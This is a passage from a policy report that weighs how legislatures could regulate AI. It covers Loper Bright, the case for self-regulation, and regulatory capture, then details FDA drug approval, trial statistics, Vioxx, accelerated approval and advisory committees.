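Legislatures still need their own experts when they delegate to agencies. *Agenda Influence Under Information Asymmetry* (2026) compared the capacity of congressional committees with the presence of agencies in 20 policy areas, over Congresses from 1973 to the mid-2010s. In stable periods, greater committee capacity tended to accompany greater agency presence. Agencies took the place of congressional capacity only during sudden upheavals when one party controlled both Congress and the presidency. The pattern is a correlation, but it makes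 sense because a committee with good staff knows which officials to call and what to ask them.

### What Loper Bright changed

The Supreme Court's June 2024 decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* made it riskier for Congress to delegate power to agencies in vague terms. The case concerned a fisheries rule, but the decision applies to federal agencies generally. It overruled *Chevron*, the 1984 precedent that required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of a statute if Congress had not clearly settled the point.

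Judges must now find the best reading themselves. They may give weight to the agency's view, particularly if the agency has held it consistently since the law was new, but they do not have to follow it. Suppose Congress required companies to report any "dangerous capability" of a model and did not define the phrase. Under *Chevron*, the agency could have defined it and revised the definition as models improved. Under *Loper Bright*, a court could settle the meaning, and Congress would probably have to pass a new law to change it.

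Congress can avoid much of this by stating explicitly that the agency should decide. The Supreme Court gave the example of a statute that requires nuclear power companies to tell the Nuclear Regulatory Commission about any defect that could create a "substantial safety hazard", and lets the Commission define that phrase in its regulations. Congress can also use flexible words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable", which leave the agency room to choose.

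Under the decision, legislators need to be more precise about who decides, but not always about the technology. Writing a sentence that lets an agency define "frontier model" and update the definition would be far easier for them than writing a definition meant to last twenty years. They still have to notice which words will matter, and Justice Elena Kagan pointed out in her dissent that some ambiguities appear decades later, over issues nobody could have foreseen.

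If Congress prefers to write the details itself, it will need more help. Witnesses at a House hearing held within a month of the *Loper Bright* decision disagreed about a good deal, but all of them thought that more specific laws would require more and better staff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024). Congress may also carry on as before. The Congressional Research Service cites a comparison of state legislatures which found that the degree to which state courts deferred to agencies had almost no effect on how much legislators did, though the researcher warned that states may be a poor guide to Congress.

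*Loper Bright* concerns what a statute means. Federal law still requires judges to defer to an agency's factual findings and to policy choices within its powers. A court would decide for itself whether "dangerous capability" includes help with cyberattacks, unless Congress had left the definition to the agency. It would be much more reluctant to overrule the agency's finding that a particular model had given that help in a test.

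The Supreme Court underlined the difference in May 2025, when it gave agencies "substantial deference" on the scope and content of environmental impact statements, according to Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025). The law firm Fredrikson notes that judges must be at their "most deferential" towards the scientific judgements and predictions in such reviews, and thinks the Court does not currently intend to extend *Loper Bright* to factual questions.

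Glicksman (2025) sees *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* as a conflict between two of the Supreme Court's tendencies, its hostility to agencies and its narrow reading of environmental law. If the narrow reading explains the result, the Court may defer less to an agency in another field, so an AI regulator should perhaps not rely too heavily on the decision.

The line between law and science can also be hard to find. Kagan gave the example of a statute that lets the FDA regulate any "protein". Whether a chain of amino acids counts as one is a question about both the meaning of a word and biochemistry. She doubted that many judges would feel confident answering it, and asked who would now decide the rules that constrain AI. The majority replied that courts had handled technical statutes before *Chevron*, informed by the agency's experience. Desai's *Loper Bright as Jurisprudence*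 treats the decision more as a declaration of the courts' independence than as an attempt to destroy the administrative state.

### Ignorance as an argument for self-regulation

Some people conclude from this that government should leave AI to the companies. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, said in a 2023 television interview that nobody in government could get AI right. He thought the industry could get it roughly right, and that government could then put a regulatory structure around the result.

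Adam Scott Wandt, a professor of public policy, argued in The Washington Times (2024) that Congress lacks the knowledge to manage new technologies in detail, and that markets should determine the future of AI. Some legislators agree that Congress lacks this knowledge. Senator Ted Cruz, for example, has said that Congress "doesn't know what the hell it's doing in this area".

Wandt's best example is radio. In 1927 Congress told a new commission to make sure that broadcasts served the "public interest". That mandate eventually led to the fairness doctrine, which was supposed to balance the views on air and which Wandt blames for chilling free speech for decades. But Congress delegated the regulation of radio instead of micromanaging it, and gave the commission almost no guidance on its purpose. The lesson is therefore at least as much about vague goals as about ignorance.

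Wandt's example of cars supports his case less well. In the 1960s, a California legislator pushed to ban cars with internal combustion engines, and similar bills reached Congress. Cars became far cleaner without a ban, and Wandt gives much of the credit to innovation and consumer demand, but some to government emissions standards. He also expects existing rules in health care, finance and energy to protect people from AI, although the legislators behind those rules were not experts either.

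The larger difficulty is that ignorance in Congress is little evidence that companies will regulate themselves well. A company may know more than the government about a risk and still have a commercial reason to accept it. Schmidt's claim was also about government as a whole, which can hire people with the expertise legislators lack.

Research on regulatory capture gives another reason to be wary of Schmidt's proposal, but it also raises doubts about whether delegation solves the problem. *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner, 2010) describes how a group can gain control of a rule by supplying too much information. An American agency must consider every comment it receives. Well-funded groups send letters, technical memoranda, formal comments and petitions, and their lawyers can later appeal. Agency staff run short of time, and groups that can no longer afford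 to read the record drop out, so the agency hears mostly from one side.

This can happen even when officials are determined to resist the industry and nobody is trying to manipulate them. Wagner drew mainly on pollution and toxic chemicals, but frontier AI is vulnerable too, because the issues are technical and one side has most of the money and data. A badly written disclosure law could make matters worse, because a company could comply by sending thousands of pages that the agency had no time to read. Wagner's remedies include having judges defer more readily to rules that a balanced range of groups actively helped make, and giving agency staff time to draft ideas before lobbyists and lawyers get involved.

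For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy. Fifteen said the industry influences policy by setting the agenda, and nine said it does so by managing information. The experts worried mainly that regulatory capture would lead to weak rules, rules with the wrong priorities or no rules. Because these interviews record what informed people suspect, they cannot establish how often companies succeed in influencing policy.

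Companies also help to produce the research that policymakers read. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) examines a well-known call for evidence-based policy and reports that five of its seventeen authors had industry affiliations that the call did not disclose. The paper also warns of a "Deny and Delay Playbook", in which demands for more evidence delay regulation until long after it is needed. Calls for more evidence can be sincere, and the evidence on AI is often thin, but legislators should ask who would fund the missing research and what rules would apply in the meantime.

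Opponents of regulation can also point to the risk of capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that legislators who hurry to protect the public may instead expose it to capture, and that the danger is greater where technology moves fast and the industry knows more than its regulators. This is a good reason to avoid rushed and complicated laws, but a weaker reason for self-regulation, since the industry would then already be setting its own rules.

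### What gets a legislator's attention

Advocates of expertise tend to assume that legislators respond to facts, at least on technical subjects. Schiff and Schiff tested this assumption in a late 2021 field experiment, reported in *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*. Working with an AI think tank, they sent each of more than 7,300 state legislative offices one of six emails, chosen at random. Some emails told a story, some gave expert information with a fact sheet, and the control emails gave only background on the think tank. Each type came in two versions, one about economic and technological competition and the other about ethics. One story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a face recognition error.

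The researchers counted an office as engaged if someone clicked through to read more, or registered for or attended a webinar that December. Compared with the control emails, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%. These increases are relative, so if 10 in every 100 control offices had engaged, about 13 would have in each of the other groups. Stories did at least as well as expert information, but the experiment provides little evidence that they did better. The economic and ethical versions attracted equal interest.

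Schiff and Schiff suggest that stories help legislators get up to speed quickly, but clicks can't show this, because a person can open a link about a wrongful arrest and learn nothing about error rates. The experiment does show that an advocate with a vivid case can get a hearing as easily as one with a fact sheet, and a company can tell stories as well as a campaign group can. Legislatures with more staff and money engaged more, so the offices that most needed outside information were often harder to reach. But legislators in states that had not yet passed AI laws were more likely to respond.

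Briefings don't have to reach every legislator. The political scientist Adam Zelizer told the Niskanen Center, a think tank, that he had briefed about 75 legislators in a Southern state on real bills. He found that lawmakers take cues from their best-informed colleagues, and that new information can spread this way to members who never attended a briefing. The bills were not about AI, but a chamber could plausibly manage with a handful of members who understand AI well, though much would then depend on who had briefed them.

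## How does a drug regulator decide whether a drug works?

Congress barred companies from selling a drug without evidence, but it left the FDA to decide what evidence would be good enough and has never told companies how to test a drug. These rules came from two statutes, passed 24 years apart, each after a disaster.

### The laws of 1938 and 1962

In the early twentieth century, an American company could sell a medicine without testing it on anyone. A 1906 law required honest labels and little else. When government chemists tested Clark Stanley's Snake Oil Liniment in 1916 and found mostly mineral oil, Stanley paid a $20 fine, as Javorsky recounts in *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence*.

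In 1937 a company dissolved an antibiotic in a poisonous solvent and sold it as Elixir Sulfanilamide. It killed more than 100 people, many of them children. Selling it untested was legal, and the FDA could seize the remaining bottles only because the word "elixir" implied that the liquid contained alcohol, which it did not.

Under the law that Congress passed the next year, a company had to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. The law required "adequate tests by all methods reasonably applicable" but did not list the tests. The company could begin selling the drug without the FDA's approval if the agency did not object within 60 days, a period the agency could extend to 180.

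Frances Kelsey, a newly hired FDA reviewer, was working under that deadline in 1960 when she received the application for thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in dozens of countries. She knew of reports of nerve damage in long-term users and thought the company's evidence was poor, so she kept asking for more, and each request restarted the clock. The American licensee visited dozens of times to press her. In 1961 reports arrived from Europe of severe birth defects, which affected at least 10,000 children. Kelsey's refusal to accept weak evidence about nerve damage had kept the drug off the American market, although she had not predicted the birth defects.

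The thalidomide scandal was about safety, but Congress responded by requiring proof of effectiveness as well. Since 1962 a company has needed the FDA's explicit approval to sell a new drug, whereas before it could proceed if the FDA did not object. The company must supply "substantial evidence" that the drug works. The statute defines this as adequate and well-controlled investigations by qualified experts, from which such experts could fairly conclude that the drug has the effect claimed for it.

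That definition does not mention placebos, numbers of patients or statistical tests. The FDA put the scientific requirements into a regulation in 1970, and the Supreme Court upheld its approach in 1973. The regulation tells companies to separate the drug's effect from other influences, such as the natural course of the disease, the placebo effect and biased observation. It lists the usual ways to do so, including a control group and random assignment. The legislators who voted for the 1962 law needed to understand only that a company's claim or a doctor's impression was not enough to show that a drug works.

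### From the first dose to Phase 3

Suppose a company hopes its pill will prevent second heart attacks. According to the AI Now Institute, before giving the pill to anyone, the company must send the FDA its animal results, the design of the first study, the lead investigator's qualifications and the approval of an ethics board. The agency then has 30 days to object. This step also dates from the thalidomide affair. While Kelsey was holding up the drug's sale, American doctors gave it to some 20,000 patients as an experimental medicine.

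Phase 1 usually involves 20 to 100 people, often healthy volunteers. Investigators start with a low dose and raise it gradually, watching for side effects and measuring how long the drug stays in the blood. Phase 2 involves up to several hundred patients. Investigators compare doses and look for the first signs of benefit, often in a blood test, because a few hundred patients will have too few events such as heart attacks to compare. Phase 3 involves several hundred to several thousand patients and compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment. The company exposes more people at each step only if the results so far justify it.

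Most drugs that enter human trials never reach the market. The trade group BIO and its partners tracked drug programmes from 2011 to 2020 and found that 52% moved from Phase 1 to Phase 2. Of those, 29% went on to Phase 3, and 58% of the Phase 3 programmes led to an application. The FDA approved 91% of the applications. At these rates, about 79 of every 1,000 drugs that enter Phase 1 reach the market. Companies seldom apply for a drug whose trials have failed, so the high approval rate is not by itself evidence that the FDA is lenient.

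Before Phase 3, the company and the FDA agree on an endpoint, the outcome that will decide whether the trial has succeeded. The company has to name it in advance because choosing it after seeing the results would make success too easy. If a company tested a useless drug on 20 unrelated outcomes, each with a 2.5% chance of a false success, it would have about a 40% chance of at least one false success.

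### How many patients a trial needs

Phase 3 has to be large because many useful drugs help only a small share of the people who take them. Suppose 10% of these patients would have another heart attack within two years on a placebo, and the company hopes to cut that to 7%. It assigns patients to the pill or the placebo at random, and neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting which. With 100 patients in each group, the company could expect ten heart attacks in the placebo group and seven in the pill group, a difference that might easily be due to chance.

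Statisticians therefore fix two numbers in advance. The first is the chance that a useless drug will appear to work, usually 2.5%. The second is the chance that a drug as good as the company hopes will pass, often 80%, which they call the trial's power. The number of patients needed in each group is then approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two heart attack rates, 1.96 comes from the 2.5%, and 0.84 comes from the 80%. For rates of 10% and 7%, the part in square brackets is 0.1551 and the squared difference is 0.0009, which gives about 1,350 patients per group. The company could expect about 135 heart attacks in the placebo group and 95 in the drug group. To pass, it would need roughly 28 fewer heart attacks in the drug group than in the placebo group.

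The number of patients needed depends heavily on how well the drug works. If the pill halved the rate to 5%, the company would need about 430 patients per group, but if it cut the rate only to 9%, it would need about 13,500 per group. Trials on this scale are expensive. Prasad and Makary (2026), in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, cite estimates of $30 million to $150 million for a single pivotal trial, which is one of the main trials a regulator relies on to approve a drug.

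### The FDA's own analysis

If the trials succeed, the company sends the FDA an application with the results, the records of individual patients, a proposed label and a description of how it makes the drug. The agency's doctors and statisticians use the patient records to rerun the company's analysis and try others. They can check, for instance, whether the drug would still show a benefit if the patients who dropped out had done badly, or whether the benefit comes mostly from one hospital.

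Details like these can make a trial unreliable even if it looks good in summary. The FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guide for companies, gives the example of a placebo-controlled trial in which so many people drop out that the comparison is unreliable. In another example, the endpoint is how far patients walk in six minutes, but side effects reveal who is taking the drug, and those patients may try harder as a result.

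The FDA is unusual in doing this routinely. The European Medicines Agency has mostly relied on companies' own analyses, and did not begin a pilot with patient-level data until 2022.

Seeing all the data can change the conclusion about a drug. In 2000 a leading medical journal published six months of results on celecoxib, a new painkiller, which suggested that it caused fewer serious ulcers than older drugs. The FDA's reviewers had results for a longer period, over which most of that advantage disappeared. Doctors who relied on the journal had less accurate information than the regulator.

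The FDA first takes 60 days to check that an application is complete. For a drug with a new active ingredient, it then aims to decide within ten months of accepting the application, or six if the drug has priority. Under the 1938 law, a company could sell its drug if the agency missed its deadline, but now the company must wait for approval. The FDA may consult a panel of outside experts before it approves the drug or tells the company what is missing.

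To be approved, a drug must be safe as well as effective. Every drug has adverse effects, so "safe" means that the benefits outweigh the risks for the use described on the label. A cancer drug can be approved despite harms that would be unacceptable in a headache pill. The FDA can approve a drug on condition that the company runs more trials or restricts who may receive it. To change an approved drug, the company can file a supplement that builds on the evidence it has already submitted.

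### One trial or two

The 1962 statute refers to "investigations" in the plural, and for decades the FDA generally expected two successful trials. If a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of passing one trial, its chance of passing two independent trials is 0.025 × 0.025, or 1 in 1,600, which Prasad and Makary round to 6 in 10,000.

The share of approved drugs that are useless also depends on how many useless drugs companies put into trials, so it can be higher than one in 1,600. The table assumes that companies test 1,000 drugs and that every trial has 80% power.

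| Drugs that really work | Successful trials required | Working drugs that pass | Useless drugs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of 1,000 | One | 80 | About 23 |
| 100 of 1,000 | Two | 64 | Fewer than 1 |
| 500 of 1,000 | One | 400 | About 13 |
| 500 of 1,000 | Two | 320 | Fewer than 1 |

If only one in ten of the drugs tested works, more than a fifth of those that pass a single trial don't work. If half of them work, the figure is about 3%. A second trial is therefore most useful for diseases like Alzheimer's, which scientists understand poorly and for which most candidate drugs fail. But some working drugs will fail the second trial by chance.

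Congress relaxed the rule in 1997 by letting the FDA accept one trial plus "confirmatory evidence". The FDA used this power often, particularly for cancer drugs, but still preferred two trials in its 2019 draft guidance. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) examined the studies linked to every novel drug approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that the most common number of studies per approval was one from 2017 onwards.

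In February 2026 Prasad and Makary announced that one trial would be the default. Makary was then the FDA's commissioner and Prasad ran its centre for biological products, such as vaccines. They argued that two trials made sense when companies tested substances they barely understood, but that a modern company can often show how its drug acts on the disease. They added that a second trial does not help if both trials share a flaw, such as comparing the drug with an outdated treatment. This is a fair point, because the 1-in-1,600 figure depends on the trials failing independently. But shared flaws are a reason to design trials better, and a well-designed second trial would still guard against luck.

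Imatinib, a leukaemia drug that the FDA approved in 2001 based on blood counts, has been cited as an example of a drug whose benefit was obvious without a second trial. Death rates fell sharply once doctors began to use it. Few drugs work that well, and a modest benefit is much harder to distinguish from chance.

The June 2026 draft guidance expanded on the announcement. According to Latham & Watkins' *FDA Revises Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), a company that relies on one trial will generally need that trial to be "highly persuasive" or to be supported by "strong" confirmatory evidence. Strong evidence could come from trials of the same drug in a closely related disease, or of similar drugs that are already approved. Under the draft, the FDA may also address the problem in the table by demanding a threshold stricter than 2.5% when a drug had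 little chance of working to begin with. In some other cases, it may accept a looser threshold.

This is statistically sound if reviewers are free to insist on the stricter threshold. The law firm Arnold & Porter thinks the change may require the FDA to justify requesting a second trial (*FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness*, 2026). That would shift a little of the burden of proof back to the government without a change in the statute.

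The FDA has rarely withdrawn a drug because it didn't work, and defenders of the old practice can cite that record. Withdrawals are almost always about safety, according to Berry Consultants' *The rumored shift to a one trial standard for FDA substantial evidence*. But an ineffective drug is harder to notice than a dangerous one, and a drug's maker has little reason to test it again once it is on sale.

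The way the FDA developed and announced the policy also drew criticism from former senior officials, as Al-Faruque reported in *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (2026). Makary resigned in May, and by July his acting successor, Kyle Diamantas, was backing away from some policies that Makary had issued in journal articles, according to RAPS's *Diamantas backtracks on Makary's policies issued in journal articles*. The article's examples did not include the one-trial default. By then the default was in the draft guidance, on which the FDA took comments until 22 September. Guidance does not bind the agency or the companies, so a later commissioner could change the default again.

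### Rare harms, and Vioxx

Trials are much better at measuring benefits than at finding rare harms. In two trials of the heart pill, 2,700 people would take it, and the earlier phases might bring the total to 3,000. Suppose none of them had liver failure. If the true rate is r, the chance of seeing no case among n people is about e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when r is 3/n. The true rate for this pill is therefore probably below 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000.

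Trials of this size can miss a serious side effect. If the pill caused liver failure in one patient in 2,000, there would be a 22% chance that no one in the trials developed it. If a million people then took the pill, about 500 would have liver failure. To be reasonably confident that the rate was below one in 2,000, the company would need to see no cases among 6,000 people taking the pill.

Doctors can often catch a harm like this after approval, because liver failure in an otherwise healthy patient is unusual enough to make them suspect the drug. Companies must report serious and unexpected reactions to the FDA within 15 days, and the agency's staff look for patterns in the reports.

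The painkiller Vioxx caused a more ordinary kind of harm by raising the risk of heart attacks. Merck developed it to be gentler on the stomach than older arthritis drugs, and the FDA approved it in 1999. About 5,000 people had taken part in the trials, most of them for weeks or months. Heart attacks are already common among older people with arthritis, so a doctor whose patient had one had little reason to blame the painkiller.

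The first strong warning came in 2000 from VIGOR, a trial of about 8,000 patients. Heart attacks occurred in 0.4% of the patients on Vioxx and 0.1% of those on naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck suggested that naproxen was protecting the heart. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether Merck was right. The FDA lacked the power to order a new warning on the label, so it had to negotiate the wording with Merck. The label did not change until April 2002.

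In 2004, a trial with a placebo group showed that Vioxx raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Merck was testing whether the drug prevented growths in the bowel, with about 1,300 people in each group. Forty-six people on Vioxx had heart attacks, strokes or similar events, against 26 on the placebo, and the gap appeared only after about 18 months. Merck withdrew the drug that September, after around 20 million Americans had taken it. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues estimated that it had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease.

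The excess in that trial was about seven cases per 1,000 patients a year. A six-week trial with 1,000 people on Vioxx would have had less than one extra case, even if the danger had begun with the first pill. Longer trials before approval might have found the problem, but they would also have delayed every drug that turned out to be harmless.

In 2007 Congress gave the FDA power to order label changes and further studies after approval. The agency now searches the insurance and medical records of many millions of patients, which is a better way to detect a harm like that of Vioxx than waiting for doctors to become suspicious. Still, acting against a drug that people already use is harder than refusing to approve it. Most recalls are voluntary, and patients and doctors have few incentives to take part in studies of drugs that are already available.

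### Why companies study their own drugs

Amy Kapczynski, a law professor at Yale, has argued that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) treats this as one of the main lessons of drug regulation.

She argues that a good trial is a bad investment if a company can sell its product without one. The trial costs tens of millions of dollars, may show that the product is worthless, and leaves the company with higher costs than a rival that doesn't run one. If the company can't sell without the trial, it has to find out whether the product works and give the regulator the results. An approval requirement can therefore reduce shared uncertainty as well as private information.

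The best evidence for Kapczynski's view comes from the drugs that companies launched between 1938 and 1962, when they had to show only that a drug was safe. After the 1962 law, the FDA had outside experts review whether those drugs worked. By 1984 it had dealt with about 3,400 products and found more than 1,000 of them ineffective. Doctors had prescribed many of these for years, and neither they nor the manufacturers had established that the drugs didn't work.

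British researchers ran a randomised trial of streptomycin against tuberculosis in 1948, long before American law required anything similar. But without a legal requirement, companies had little reason to run such trials for every new drug.

Companies also produce the evidence that approval requires, which does not always show what doctors want to know, such as which of two approved drugs is better. A company can often win approval by showing only that its drug works better than a placebo. Kaplan found that results took longer on average to become public than the one year that the law allows.

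### Delay and cost

The oldest complaint about the 1962 law is that it keeps good drugs from patients. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the number of new drugs had fallen by more than half since the law, with little sign that those still being introduced were better. Prasad and Makary put the average time to bring a drug to market at well over seven years. Patients who die waiting for a drug are victims of the delay, even though nobody can identify them.

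Officials may have to answer to Congress for approving a dangerous drug, but seldom for delaying a good one. Javorsky, who supports an FDA for AI, thinks regulators' falling tolerance for risk is a key reason costs have risen. High costs also favour large companies, since a small one with a promising drug often has to sell itself or find a rich partner to pay for Phase 3.

Between 1950 and 2010, the number of new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending fell roughly eightyfold. Regulation cannot fully explain this, because the decline began before 1962 and continued through periods when the FDA was speeding up its reviews. A new drug also has to improve on existing drugs built up over decades, many of them now cheap, and researchers have already found the easier targets. Peltzman also counted every drug that failed to reach the market as a loss, but the FDA's review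 of the older drugs showed that many had been worthless.

The FDA may still have set the balance wrongly. It could demand less evidence for a drug that treats a fatal disease with no existing treatment than for one that treats a mild disease with several, and AIDS patients and their supporters pressed it to do so in the late 1980s.

### Approval on indirect evidence

The FDA introduced accelerated approval in 1992, partly in response to those protests. It lets a company win approval based on a surrogate endpoint, an early measurement that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. In cancer, a shrinking tumour can stand in for longer survival, which can save years because the company doesn't have to wait to see how long patients live. After approval, the company must run a further trial to confirm the benefit.

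A drug can improve a surrogate measure and still harm patients. In the 1980s, doctors prescribed drugs such as flecainide to suppress irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, because patients with irregular beats were more likely to die. The drugs did suppress the irregular beats, but in a later placebo-controlled trial of flecainide and a similar drug, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on the placebo.

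The confirming trial is supposed to catch such mistakes, but it can take years. In 2011 the FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth. The confirming trial failed in 2019, but the drug stayed on the market until the FDA withdrew its approval in 2023. In 2024, Ian Liu and colleagues reported on 46 accelerated approvals granted to cancer drugs more than five years earlier. Confirming trials had shown a benefit in survival or quality of life for only 43% of them, but the FDA had converted 63% to full approval.

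Supporters reply that a dying patient may reasonably prefer an uncertain drug now to a proven one in five years. That argument is strong as long as the confirming trial happens. But once a drug is on sale, patients have less reason to join a trial in which they might get a placebo, and the company has less reason to hurry. In 2022 Congress let the FDA require companies to have the confirming trial under way before approval, and made it easier to withdraw a drug that fails.

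### Fees from industry

Drug companies pay for much of the FDA's work. Congress introduced user fees in 1992, when reviews often took more than two years and the agency said it lacked the staff to go faster. A company now pays more than $4 million for a full application, and fees cover about two-thirds of what the FDA spends on regulating human drugs. The median review time for a standard application fell from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 in 2001, according to the Government Accountability Office.

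The AI Now Institute objects that the FDA must regularly account for its budget to the companies it reviews, which gives those companies leverage. The fee law also expires every five years, and before Congress renews it, the FDA negotiates its performance goals with the industry. The current version runs until September 2027.

The company pays whether or not the FDA approves its drug, so the fee doesn't directly reward approval. The subtler danger is that reviewers will rush, because the goals mostly concern speed and a missed deadline is easier to notice than a careless review, which may take years to come to light. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in 2008 that drugs approved just before their deadlines later had more safety problems than others. Congress could avoid these incentives by funding reviews from taxes, but it would then have to find the money every year, and the slow reviews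 of the 1980s happened under that system.

### Staff cuts and one-month reviews

The FDA can reanalyse trials only if it keeps staff who know how. According to the FDA's *Net Hiring Data*, its drug centre had 6,044 employees at the end of September 2024 and 4,888 at the end of December 2025, a fall of 19%. The centre for biological products shrank by 18% over the same period. In the three months to September 2025, the drug centre lost 746 people and hired six.

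Makary told senators in 2025 that the layoffs had mainly affected administrative staff and that the agency was on track to meet its review deadlines, according to RAPS's *FDA proposes FY 2026 budget*. The hiring data can't confirm the first claim because they don't separate reviewers from other staff. The second claim fits the record so far. The FDA Group, a consultancy, found in *FDA Drug Reviews Held Steady in 2025 Despite Historic Staffing Losses* that reviews kept to their usual pace in 2025, but it warned that the agency had much less margin for error. Farhat (2026) reported in *USFDA to Hire 2,200 Staff After Major Layoffs* that some staff said they were struggling to meet deadlines.

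Speed is also the easiest thing to measure. An understaffed agency can meet its deadlines by doing fewer of its own analyses, and as Vioxx showed, the consequences may take years to appear.

After losing more than 3,000 employees across the agency, the FDA has since announced plans, in June 2026, to fill 2,200 posts, and it still had more than 1,000 vacancies in November, according to Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*. Its leadership has also been unstable. The main drug-review centre had six heads between January 2025 and July 2026, as Beasley reported in *Biotech experts want FDA drug reviews based on science, not politics*. Diamantas resigned with effect from 4 December, and Sara Brenner became the next acting commissioner, according to Bascom and Cooper (2026), in *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*. The president's nominee for the permanent post, Heidi Overton,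 was still awaiting confirmation in November.

During these losses, the FDA began promising some companies much faster decisions. In 2025, Makary introduced national priority vouchers, which BioPharm International (2026) describes as offering one-month reviews for drugs that officials judge to serve "national interests". The agency had long given some drugs priority, but on medical grounds and with a target of six months.

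A month may be enough if the company has sent in much of its data early and the benefit is large. But it leaves little time to follow up an odd pattern in the patient records or to ask the company for more data, which is how Kelsey stopped thalidomide. Whether a drug serves the national interest is also a much broader question than a medical one, and partly a political judgement. John Crowley, who heads the trade group BIO, has called on the FDA to standardise its reviews. Investors also have reason to want standard reviews, because a company deciding whether to spend $150 million on a trial needs to know what evidence the agency will accept when the trial ends.

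## What do outside expert panels add?

The FDA's own staff do most of the evaluation of a new drug, but the agency can also refer a difficult application to an advisory committee, a panel of outside experts with no power to decide. The FDA has 31 standing committees. For drugs and biological products, it can choose whether to convene one and whether to follow its advice, according to RAPS's *FDA's adcomm process needs reform, researchers say*.

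### How a committee meets

Most members are physicians, researchers and statisticians, and there are usually patient and consumer representatives too. Permanent members serve for several years. The FDA adds temporary voting members who know the subject of a particular meeting (Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021*). An industry representative may join the discussion but cannot vote.

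Federal law bars panel members from advising on a matter that affects their own finances, for example because they hold shares in the company or a competitor. The FDA can waive the rule if its need for someone's expertise outweighs the conflict, but it has to publish the waiver before the meeting.

The FDA has paid less attention to the members who represent patients and consumers. *Patient and Consumer Reps on FDA Advisory Committees Frequently Tied to Pharma-Funded* (Millman, 2026) describes a University of Southern California study of nearly 240 voting meetings held between 2013 and 2022. In nearly 40% of the meetings, at least one of these representatives had active ties to a drugmaker-funded advocacy group. In 11%, the group had received money from the company whose product the panel was reviewing. These figures don't show that the ties changed any votes, but the public often had no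 way to know about the ties.

Before a meeting, the company and the FDA normally each write a briefing document, and the agency posts both online. At the meeting, both sides present their analyses and answer questions, and members of the public can speak. The panel members then vote simultaneously, so that they can't be swayed by each other's votes, and explain their decisions.

The FDA writes the questions its panels vote on, and the wording can affect the vote. In 2019 it asked its cancer committee whether to delay approval of selinexor, a blood cancer drug, until a further trial had results. The committee voted 8–5 to wait. A member who thought the drug probably worked could have voted to wait but answered yes if asked whether its benefits outweighed its risks. The FDA approved the drug without waiting for the results.

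### How often the FDA follows the vote

Audrey Zhang and her colleagues compared 376 panel votes from 2008 to 2015 with the FDA's later decisions. The agency followed the panel's recommendation 78% of the time, according to BioWorld's *FDA to advisory committees we hear your opinion but*. It was stricter than the panel after 23% of favourable votes and more lenient after 19% of unfavourable ones, and it disagreed with the panel more often when the panel was divided, according to MedCity News' *FDA often goes against advisory committee recommendations when votes are divided* (2019).

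Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, examined 409 meetings on drugs from 2010 to 2021 and found agreement in 88% of the votes they could compare. For new drugs, the result depends on how long one waits:

| Panel's vote on a new drug | FDA approved it within a year | FDA approved it by November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
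| For approval | 85% | 97% |
| Against approval | 12% | 33% |

A year after a vote, the FDA looks about as strict as its panels, but over a longer period it looks more lenient. Companies whose drugs lost a vote often came back with more data, and the median drug approved after a negative vote took almost two years to win approval. Such an approval therefore does not always mean that the FDA overruled its advisers, though the agency seldom reconvened the panel to look at the new data.

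High agreement between panels and the FDA does not prove that the panels have much influence. Daval and colleagues point out that the advice may persuade the FDA, that the advisers may be good at predicting what the FDA already intends to do, or that the FDA may arrange the meeting to favour the decision it wants. In *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, Forrest, Lodge and colleagues (2026) reviewed 15 studies of such influences. Close agreement between panels and the FDA was the most consistently supported finding, but the reviewers stress that influence on an agency is hard to demonstrate.

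The FDA also consulted its panels less often. Panel meetings on drugs fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021, and the share of newly approved drugs that had gone before a panel fell from more than half in 2010 to 6% in 2021. The FDA agreed with all its panels' recommendations in 2022, according to figures in Pink Sheet's *Advisory Committee Disagreement With US FDA On Approval Decisions An Increasingly Rare*, but full agreement is easier to achieve when the agency chooses which questions to ask.

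### Aducanumab

Aducanumab is an antibody that clears a protein called amyloid from the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Its maker, Biogen, stopped both Phase 3 trials in 2019 because an early analysis predicted failure. After analyzing more data, the company concluded that a high dose had slightly slowed patients' decline in one trial. The other trial still showed no benefit.

In November 2020 the FDA asked a committee whether the favourable trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. According to *Only 6 Percent of Novel Drug Approvals in 2021 Involved Advisory Committee*, ten of the 11 members opposed the drug and the eleventh was uncertain.

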